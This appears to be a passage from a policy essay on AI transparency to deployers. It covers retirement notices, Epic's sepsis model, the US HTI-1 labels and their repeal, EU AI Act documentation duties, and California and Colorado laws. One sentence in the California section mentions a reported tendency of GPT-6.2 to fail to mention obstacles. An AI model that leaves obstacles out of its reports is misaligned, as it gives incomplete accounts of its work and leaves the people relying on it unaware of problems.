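|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
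| Whisper, OpenAI's hosted version | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 | 184 |

Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice, close to its minimum, for all five rounds of model retirements it announced in 2026. If demand were steadily improving these terms, the notice periods should be getting longer. Two months is a short time for a company to choose a replacement, test it on real consultations and persuade its hospital customers to accept it.

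In 2025, OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 as a steadier choice for developers who didn't want the moving alias. It then gave them about three months' notice that it would retire the model, half its stated minimum for generally available models, and its list of retirements gives no reason. OpenAI may have had a safety or compliance concern, or it may not count GPT-4.1 as generally available. Either way, a deployer that planned on six months' notice would have had to switch about three months earlier than expected. Deployers who run OpenAI's Whisper from its open weights can keep using it as long as they like.

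News of a change may also fail to reach everyone who depends on the model. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those who use it through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. A clinic that buys software built on the model relies on its supplier to pass the message on.

Many users depend on models that developers are retiring. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 research papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 per cent used at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 per cent used at least one that its developer had already shut down. Only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

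Researchers are not typical deployers, and some may have set a specific version in their code without reporting it. But they need to be able to repeat their experiments, so if even they seldom report which version they used, developers probably feel little pressure to keep old versions running. Losing an old version can also matter commercially. If a patient disputes a note that a now-retired model wrote two years ago, the software company can't rerun the model to see whether it tends to make that mistake.

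### Changes that deployers have to find for themselves

Demand is the most likely reason that developers offer fixed model versions, retirement notices and change logs. All 13 developers in the transparency index publish change logs, but at least six of them have no public versioning protocol.

Customers don't get a timely comparison of how the old and new versions behave. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Changelog* listed settings the model no longer accepts. Software that still uses them would return errors immediately. OpenAI tells customers to check for differences in the answers by running typical requests through both models before they switch, and Anthropic gives similar advice. This is reasonable up to a point, because only the clinic's supplier has the clinic's recordings. But the developer could test both versions once for common changes, such as answer length, refusals and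 ignored instructions, and spare thousands of customers the same work.

Customers also get no notice of changes to the servers. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic warns that it can change the request routing, the safety filters and the way the model picks words without changing the model's name. It says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic tells customers there that if a fixed version behaves differently, such an update "is the most likely cause", but it doesn't say when it made an update or what the update changed.

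This is defensible, because Anthropic didn't know about the 2025 faults when it introduced them and so could not have warned anyone, and a log of every adjustment to its servers might be too long for customers to read. It would be more useful for the developer to test its live service with a fixed set of questions every day and publish the results, so that customers could see a drop in quality soon after it happened. After the faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use, but it did not offer to publish the results.

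## The Epic sepsis model and the US rule on labelling clinical software

Hospitals that buy record systems from Epic, a large American seller, are better placed to question a model's developer than a small company that uses a model through an API. They deal with Epic directly, pay it large sums over many years, and employ doctors and statisticians who can judge its answers. If market demand can make a developer disclose how often its model fails, it should have done so for these hospitals.

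One of Epic's models predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before staff do. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

### Two accuracy figures for one model

Epic described the model's accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, which means the model would rank roughly eight in ten such pairs correctly.

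Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model by the time the study came out, although nobody had adequately evaluated it.

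In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the analysis behind Epic's figure wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but it's a poor guide to when the illness began. A model judged against billing codes can therefore be counted as correct even if its score rises only after doctors have started treatment.

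The theory of unraveling assumes that the buyer and the seller understand a proven number the same way. A hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" without knowing the definition behind it could have been misled by it, even though it was honestly reported.

### What 1,000 hospital stays would look like

A hospital can't work out from an AUC how many alerts its nurses will get, because that depends on the threshold. Wong and colleagues used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83 per cent of the other patients, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. The table applies these rates to 1,000 stays.

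| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to assess 181 patients to find 23 with sepsis, or about eight for each true case, and the model would miss the other 47 sepsis cases. If each assessment took ten minutes, responding to the alerts would take about 30 hours of staff time.

Many of the 23 would gain little from the alert because doctors were already treating them. Wong and colleagues found that the model raised an alert when clinicians had not given antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis at Michigan, or 7 per cent. At that rate, the model would help with about five of the 70 cases in the table at most, so the hospital would handle some 36 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

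### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic told Healthcare IT News that the model is meant to identify hard-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss. It also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a specialist team that wants to flag more possible cases.

The objection is partly fair. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would probably have missed more of the 70 cases than the 47 it did miss. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. And the patients Epic describes, those whom staff might otherwise miss, are the five in the example, so the model does rather poorly at the purpose Epic states for it.

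The model did better in some hospitals than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matched Epic's best figure. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An accurate figure from another hospital could therefore have badly misled a cancer hospital.

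Epic has since developed a second version. The published tests may have prompted it to, though software companies also update their products without public criticism. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a big improvement on 0.63, although the hospitals and methods differ. But accuracy still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false.

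A model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and a model catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 15 per cent of the rest. It would raise 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones. A hospital that saw only the AUC would not know to plan for so many false alerts. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence unhelpful alerts.

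### Why hospitals didn't find out first

Michigan Medicine's researchers found the problem in the hospital's own records, and other large hospitals could have done the same. Yet according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation*, health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally. Any explanation of why they skip this step is partly guesswork, because the sepsis studies measured accuracy, not purchasing decisions, but the way hospitals buy this software is a plausible reason.

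Epic offers the sepsis model together with its record system, a practice economists call bundling. A hospital choosing a record system has to consider billing, prescriptions, appointments and much else, so one prediction model is unlikely to determine its choice. Once the system is in place, the hospital can turn the model on without seeking competing bids, so it may never reach the stage when a buyer would normally ask how often the product fails.

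A hospital that later learns of a fault can't easily leave Epic. It would have to move millions of records, retrain its staff and rebuild its connections to laboratories and pharmacies. If these switching costs came to $50 million and a better sepsis model were worth $1 million a year, the hospital would need 50 years to recover its money, and Epic can work that out too. The hospital could connect a separate sepsis tool to Epic's system, but it would then pay extra for something it already has.

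Silence about the model therefore cost Epic little, because it had probably made the sale years earlier, for other reasons.

Local testing is also expensive. The Michigan study had 12 authors, including doctors, nurses and an engineer. To repeat it, a hospital must decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began, which is what Michigan and Epic disagreed about. A small rural hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can do this.

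Even a hospital that can afford the test has a reason to wait for another to run it, because it would pay the whole cost while every other Epic customer could read the results for free. Michigan's researchers published anyway, as academics usually do. Hospitals without a research department had no academic reason to publish, and their combined demand to know the failure rate could be large even though none of them would pay to measure it.

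### Thirty-one facts about each tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, then required vendors to supply such facts. ONC certifies software for health records. Certification is voluntary, but vendors that want to sell to hospitals have little choice but to seek it, because hospitals need certified systems to take part in certain Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96 per cent of hospitals had one.

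On 9 January 2024 ONC (2024) published a rule known as HTI-1, which added a requirement that vendors show users a set of "source attributes" describing each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from an association for health technology professionals, gives the deadline as 31 December 2024 and says the descriptions had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. The 31 attributes covered all five kinds of information that deployers need.

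| What a deployer needs | Some of the source attributes |
|---|---|
| Instructions for use | what the tool produces, its intended use, uses outside its scope |
| Test results | how the developer validated the tool and how well it performed |
| Failure modes | known risks and limitations |
| Training data | descriptions of the training and test data, use of demographic data |
| Notice of changes | release and revision dates, plans for maintenance and monitoring |

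The label also had to state who built the tool and who funded it. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their tools and send ONC a summary of how they did so, for publication. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* records that many commenters on the draft rule feared exposing trade secrets. ONC replied that it saw no new risk to proprietary information.

A label like this would have helped with the sepsis model, though perhaps not enough. Epic could have truthfully listed the model's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. But a careful reader of the validation section might have asked how Epic defined sepsis and whether anyone had tested the model outside the hospitals that supplied the data. The label could not have shown a cancer hospital how often the model would fail on its own patients.

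When ONC justified the rule, it estimated that the labels would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

### The agency removes the labels

In December 2025, less than a year after the labels became compulsory, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would abolish them. ONC's page, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, and the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), both now describe it as final. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, so vendors must still show the labels until then.

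ONC will no longer make vendors display source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of predictive tools as the rule had required (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC had planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, Healthcare Dive reported at the time. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but ONC still decided to drop the labels.

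ONC's main argument was that nobody used the labels. Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical knowledge to read them while treating patients. ONC said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a label, or that a label had led a hospital to drop a poor model or test one on its own data. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals to find the information valuable, and that the savings it had forecast, including those for sepsis, were not appearing.

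This is weak evidence of how much people used the labels. Hospitals rarely publish records of which documents their staff open, and the vendors who reported low use had to pay for the labels. Less than a year is also a short time for research to be published on whether hospitals choose better software. A count of how often users opened the labels at, say, 20 hospitals would have been more informative. Still, nobody had produced evidence for ONC's forecast of billions in savings either.

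The cost figures do not isolate the labels either. Pennic reports a saving of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, the present value of about $108 million a year. HHS, the health department, had earlier estimated that the original proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of work in the first year. Both totals cover many requirements unrelated to AI, so neither shows whether the labels cost more than they were worth.

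### How hospitals, vendors and researchers responded

TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association supported much of the proposal but disagreed with removing the labels. The National Rural Health Association, whose members include small hospitals, said in its letter to ONC that it had backed HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary published on a site about AI in medicine, says that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal.

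Vendors were happier. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record systems, said it was "pleased" that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention the labels. Vendors had earlier complained that ONC imposed strict duties on makers of certified record software but not on the many other companies that sell AI to hospitals. The complaint was reasonable, because a vendor that honestly lists its model's limits can lose business to a rival that doesn't have to. Extending the duty to all these companies would have removed that disadvantage just as abolishing it did, but ONC lacked the authority to cover them all.

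The pattern of support counts somewhat against the strongest form of the market claim, that buyers already get everything they want through their contracts. If that were true, hospitals would have had little reason to defend the rule, and vendors would have saved little by escaping it. But a hospital gives up almost nothing by supporting a rule when vendors do the work, so the hospitals' letters show only that they would rather have the labels than not.

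### Did buyers not need the facts, or was the format wrong?

If the vendors are right that the labels get little use, the reason may be that hospitals didn't need the information. Or hospitals may have needed it, but the labels showed it to the wrong people at the wrong time.

In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" But a description of the training data won't help much when a nurse sees an alert and has to decide whether to examine the patient.

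The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the labels were more useful to the staff who buy software and check that it complies with the rules. Nonalgorithmic makes the same point about hospital committees that approve AI tools. Such a committee might read a label once, before turning on a model that will score 30,000 patients a year. If ten members open the label, click counts would show ten readers among thousands of employees, although those ten made the decision.

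At least some institutions planned to use the labels in this way. *ONC HTI-1*, a chapter in a guide for academic medical centres, lists the source attributes as a required item when a centre considers a new clinical AI tool. It also reports that several large centres adopted model cards for tools they had built themselves. The guide doesn't show whether a label ever changed a decision, and large academic centres are the hospitals most likely to have committees that read the labels.

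Hospitals also normally gained access to a label only after buying the software, because HTI-1 required vendors to show source attributes to the software's users. A hospital could ask for labels during negotiations, but the rule did not create a public list for comparing different vendors' sepsis models. The rule therefore did little to start the competition that unraveling depends on.

On balance, the labels' format explains their low use better than a lack of need does. Clinicians probably didn't need the labels at the bedside, but the sepsis case shows that someone in the hospital needed the facts. Demand still isn't enough, because a hospital can want to know a model's failure rate and still not get it. It won't replace its whole record system over one model, and it can't make other hospitals share the cost of a test.

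ONC's reasoning supports the same conclusion. When ONC proposed dropping a separate requirement for software to list patients' implanted devices, it predicted that vendors would keep the feature because hospitals wanted it, but it made no such prediction about the labels.

### Voluntary labels and contracts

Hospitals can still ask for the same information without a federal rule. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), part of Duke University's health system, created a voluntary label called Model Facts before ONC required anything. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* says the first label described Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model used at Duke. Anyone may copy the format, including for commercial use. ONC cited Model Facts several times in HTI-1, and DIHI later expanded the label to cover all 31 attributes.

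The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, also offers a model card that developers can fill in. A shared format makes it easier for vendors to disclose information and for buyers to spot blanks. But the developer still fills in the card, so if Epic had entered its AUC for sepsis defined by billing codes, the hospital would not have learned from the card that the figure might be much lower under another definition.

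Because the Duke label format is free, a vendor also can't cite the cost of designing a label as a reason for not publishing one. It still has to pay for the testing, though, and may still worry about how rivals and plaintiffs would use the information.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital chain is more likely to get them than a rural hospital, whereas HTI-1 gave both the same label. Contracts could also cover more sellers than the federal rule, since a hospital can demand a label from any AI seller, including those that ONC doesn't certify.

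Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overrule their AI tools. It gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, which rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore overturned 22 of every 38 decisions not to approve. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

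For a sepsis model, a record of this kind would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. Staff who overrule an alert create evidence of a false alarm, so a hospital could count most of the 158 in the example. There would be no alert to overrule for the 47 patients the model missed, so the hospital would find them only by going back through its records, as Michigan did.

After 28 December, many vendors may keep their existing labels, since deleting them would save little. Labels for new tools will be better evidence of what hospitals can get by asking, because a vendor will have to decide whether its customers care enough to justify writing them.

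## What happened when documentation became a legal duty

In August 2026, less than three months before ONC finalised its decision to drop the labels on clinical software, the European Union gained the power to fine developers that fail to document their AI models. The European rules directly test the market claim. If customers were already getting the facts they needed, a legal duty would add little, and developers could comply by compiling what they had published.

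The EU's AI Act distinguishes two kinds of organisation that depend on a model developer. A company that builds transcription software on someone else's model is a "downstream provider", and a clinic that uses the software is a "deployer". The developer gives its private documents to the downstream provider. The deployer gets only what developers publish and what its supplier passes on.

### What European law gives a product builder

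Developers of general-purpose models have four duties under the Act, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must prepare technical documentation for regulators, including their test results, and hand it over on request. They must give product builders a separate set of documents. They must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

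The documents for product builders must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents.

| What a deployer needs | What Annex XII lists |
|---|---|
| Instructions for use | intended tasks, acceptable use policy, tools and instructions for building the model into a product |
| Test results | nothing |
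| Failure modes | nothing |
| Training data | type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it |
| Notice of changes | nothing beyond the release date |

The list's firmest requirements cover facts that developers already shared freely, such as permitted and prohibited uses. The list omits test results and failure rates, although regulators can ask for test results. A product builder could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing how often it fails, and the wording of Article 53 gives that argument some support. But the article also lets developers protect their trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish the training summary.

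The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary. Its Model Documentation Form uses crosses to show whether each item should go to regulators, product builders or both.

A product builder learns whether the training data included text, images, audio or video, and which broad sources it came from, such as web crawling or the developer's own users. It also gets a description of how the developer cleaned and processed the data, with a recommended length of 300 words. Only regulators can obtain the form's entries on which languages, subjects and regions the data covers and on how the developer looked for bias. So a bank in Lyon couldn't learn from its part of the form how much French the training data contained, a figure that IBM publishes voluntarily. The form has no field for test results or failure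 rates.

Signatories also promise to update the documents when the model changes and to keep old versions until ten years after its release. If a product builder needs further information to understand the model's limitations and meet its own duties under the Act, they also promise to supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances and subject to trade secrets. The company that makes the clinic's software could therefore ask how often the model drops a negation and expect a reply within two weeks. But the code doesn't commit the developer to running new tests for a customer, so the developer might reply that it has never measured this.

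Companies that signed the code score higher on the transparency index than those that didn't, but the code almost certainly didn't cause the difference. The index scored models that were current in May 2025, and the Commission didn't publish the code until that July. Developers that were already fairly open were probably more willing to sign.

### A year of duties without fines

These duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the EU could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

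This delay created a natural experiment. Throughout the year, the legal duty stayed the same and the developers' customers presumably wanted much the same things, but the prospect of a fine grew as August 2026 approached.

For most of the year the large developers published very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European digital policy group, reproduces everything OpenAI, Google and Mistral had said about the training data for their newest models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and described its data in one sentence, which mentioned the public internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Mistral's passage was almost as short, but it disclosed that the company had trained on what people typed into its products and on the answers they received. A software company that sends patients'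 notes through one of those products would want to know that.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched developers' websites, model pages and technical reports in January 2026. They found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled one. They scored all five against up to 242 questions. In the table, "transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it.

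| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a deployer would learn from it. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, so it had relatively little to disclose on the form. Microsoft was at the other end of the scores. Asked whether public data went into Phi-4, it answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document as its legally required summary.

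As with salad dressing, the sellers with the least to hide seem to have disclosed first, and the rest waited. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, reports a much larger number, 39 public summaries, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its later page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80.

Some of that increase may come from better searching, but that would hardly explain the dates on OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a first version dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), also a first version, is dated 30 July. Once fines were possible, OpenAI published summaries around the time of launch, at least for its main model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6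 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day before the model's system card.

It is unlikely that OpenAI's customers all began to insist on a summary in the last week of July. Nearly all the practitioners in Gao and colleagues' survey said that checking a model's training data was important. This weakens the argument, which is partly right, that the summary exists mainly for copyright holders and so its absence shows only that deployers never wanted it. Either the practitioners didn't mean what they said, or their demand wasn't enough to get a summary published.

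### What the summaries leave out

The official template is six pages long. In it, developers describe the main public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data they used, and their precautions on copyright and illegal content. Open Future, which had proposed requiring exact figures, complains that the template accepts broad ranges. Still, a deployer learns much more from a completed template than from OpenAI's single sentence about GPT-5.

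Developers have not always completed the required summary well. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it assessed on enforcement day mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. An obvious explanation is that developers feared being sued, but some may have stopped using the disputed sources before training their latest models. A deployer can't tell which explanation is right. The summary for xAI's Grok described no measures against child abuse images in its section on removing illegal content. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

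The summaries also do little to help deployers track changes. OpenAI states that its figures for GPT-6 Astra cover the model and all later releases in its life cycle. Unless OpenAI revises the summary, a company that sees the model behave differently after an update can't use it to find out whether new training data is the cause.

In late August 2026 the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The companies included developers that had not published the training data form and others that had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can expect a second request and then a fine, while customers have no comparable way to make a developer answer.

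### What a bank would still not know

Outsiders can count the summaries because they are public, but product builders receive their own documents in private. The best account of what those documents lack comes from a study of a company with legal duties of its own. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist for human recruiters to choose from.

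The AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Developers of high-risk systems must show, among other things, how they manage risks, how accurate the systems are and how people can oversee them. Punzi and colleagues broke these requirements down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

The bank could answer many of the questions itself. For example, with only access to the model, it could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and count how often the two scores differ. But one question is whether the bank can see how the system calculates a score, including the steps that another company's model performs. Others are about errors in outside systems and updates that the bank doesn't control. If the model is closed, the bank may have little to offer on these points except the developer's model card.

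Annex XII doesn't solve this. Punzi and colleagues point out that everything in it also appears in the longer list for regulators, which adds a detailed account of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. The bank has to prove that its system complies, but only regulators have a right to some of the evidence the bank would need. Developers can also cite trade secrets to withhold information, and they have far more bargaining power than most of their customers.

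The gap could also affect job applicants. A rejected applicant may have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision, but the recruiters can't explain much about a score if the bank that built the system doesn't understand it either.

The Act leaves the two companies to settle the rest by contract, and it encourages the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to recommend standard terms. The office had not published any when the study was done in November 2026. Other bodies offer sample clauses, including a set that lawyers drafted in 2023 for public purchasers. A large bank can probably use these to negotiate decent terms, but a start-up that sells recruitment software probably can't, even though it would have the same duties.

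The analysis covers what the law entitles the bank to receive. It doesn't record any developer refusing a request, and a willing developer could tell the bank much more than the Act requires.

The bank also has more time than it expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties on recruitment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and Article 53 did not change. Until the later dates, a product builder can ask for documents but can't say that it needs them to meet its own high-risk duties.

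### California and Colorado

American states have legislated more narrowly. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, required developers to publish summaries of their training data from 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Deployers would face a similar limit, because a dataset's source and dates reveal little about which errors to expect.

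xAI objected even to this requirement and sued California, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that refusal, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Large sellers don't usually go to court over facts that their customers have already made them reveal, so xAI's customers had probably not obtained this information.

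California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one that states, for example, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law may have helped to make system cards routine, but it doesn't require failure rates for ordinary work, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 more often failed to mention obstacles.

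Colorado's 2024 law came closest to requiring what a deployer would ask for. It required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about known limitations, foreseeable discrimination, the type of training data and how they had evaluated performance. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026 and then revised it. The original text lists what one legislature thought deployers needed, but it isn't evidence of what developers would have supplied.

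### Who reads the documents?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have long argued that compulsory disclosure usually fails because people face far more documents than they can read, misunderstand many of those they do read, and seldom act on the ones they understand. Legislators keep requiring disclosure anyway because it looks cheap and seems to restrict nobody.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly have in mind ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as patients and borrowers. A bank's compliance team with 488 questions to answer is a different sort of reader, but a six-person software company is more like the borrower. Few of the practitioners Gao and colleagues interviewed looked into a model's risks, and a European law won't by itself get the rest to do so.

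This objection applies less to public documents, because a few expert readers can assess them on everyone else's behalf. The researchers in Dublin read dozens of summaries and published scores that any deployer can look up. But they can judge only what the summaries include. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of what a dataset contains leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. Two developers of speech models could name the same video sites as sources, even if only one had removed captions that didn't match the audio. Mismatched captions are a likely reason that Whisper invents text, so a deployer would care more about the cleaning than about the list of sources. The product builder's part of the documentation form does at least cover cleaning.

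In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) think gathering and disclosing information can put market pressure on companies, and has occasionally led them to change a model. But they warn that this guarantees nothing if readers lack context or a means of redress.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to the European summary than developers suggest. Open Future argues that the large developers all train on more or less the same public material, so their completed summaries would list nearly identical websites and reveal no real secrets. The proportions of data in a developer's mix are more sensitive, as Anthropic's experiments with books suggest, but the template's broad ranges protect those fairly well. However, if the lists are nearly identical, deployers can't use them to choose between models.

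Cost is harder to judge, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives no figures for it. The paper argues that if small open-source teams can write a summary, well-funded laboratories certainly can. The argument is convincing for the laboratories but weaker for small developers in general, because the teams that published early were unusually committed to openness, and some relied on public or licensed data that is easy to list. A small company with poor records of what it collected from the web in 2022 would have a harder time, although the Swiss team did cover four models with one document.

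### A form that buyers can ask for

A legal duty can also make buyers' own demands more effective, because unraveling depends on buyers noticing what a developer has left out. Model cards on Hugging Face use so many different headings that buyers struggle to see what is missing. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims for a "common minimal baseline". Because every summary should have the same sections, Blankvoort and colleagues could see that Microsoft's document had no section on users' data, and that Hugging Face had left out a field about synthetic data and put the answer in the next one.

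The Model Documentation Form could do the same for private documents. A hospital chain in Ohio has no rights under European law, but it can ask a supplier for the completed form before it signs a contract. A developer that sells in Europe has already written most of it, so providing a copy takes almost no extra work.

The items that only regulators can demand may help buyers too. A developer that follows the code has to record which languages its data covers and how it checked for bias, even though it doesn't have to tell customers. A bank that asks for these facts in a negotiation knows the developer has them, so the developer can't pretend to have no evidence, as a seller can in Ronald Dye's model. This should work for languages and bias checks but not for failure rates, which developers don't have to record on the form.

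The AI Office also runs a complaint channel for product builders that believe a developer's documentation falls short, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But a small company may hesitate to report the supplier its product depends on. It must also keep the developer's trade secrets confidential, so it may not be able to show the clinic every document it obtains in full.

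Buyers could use the forms to get new facts from developers, but there is little evidence so far that they have. OpenAI now describes its summaries in its customer guidance on the AI Act, which brings a document meant largely for copyright holders to the attention of companies that build on its models.
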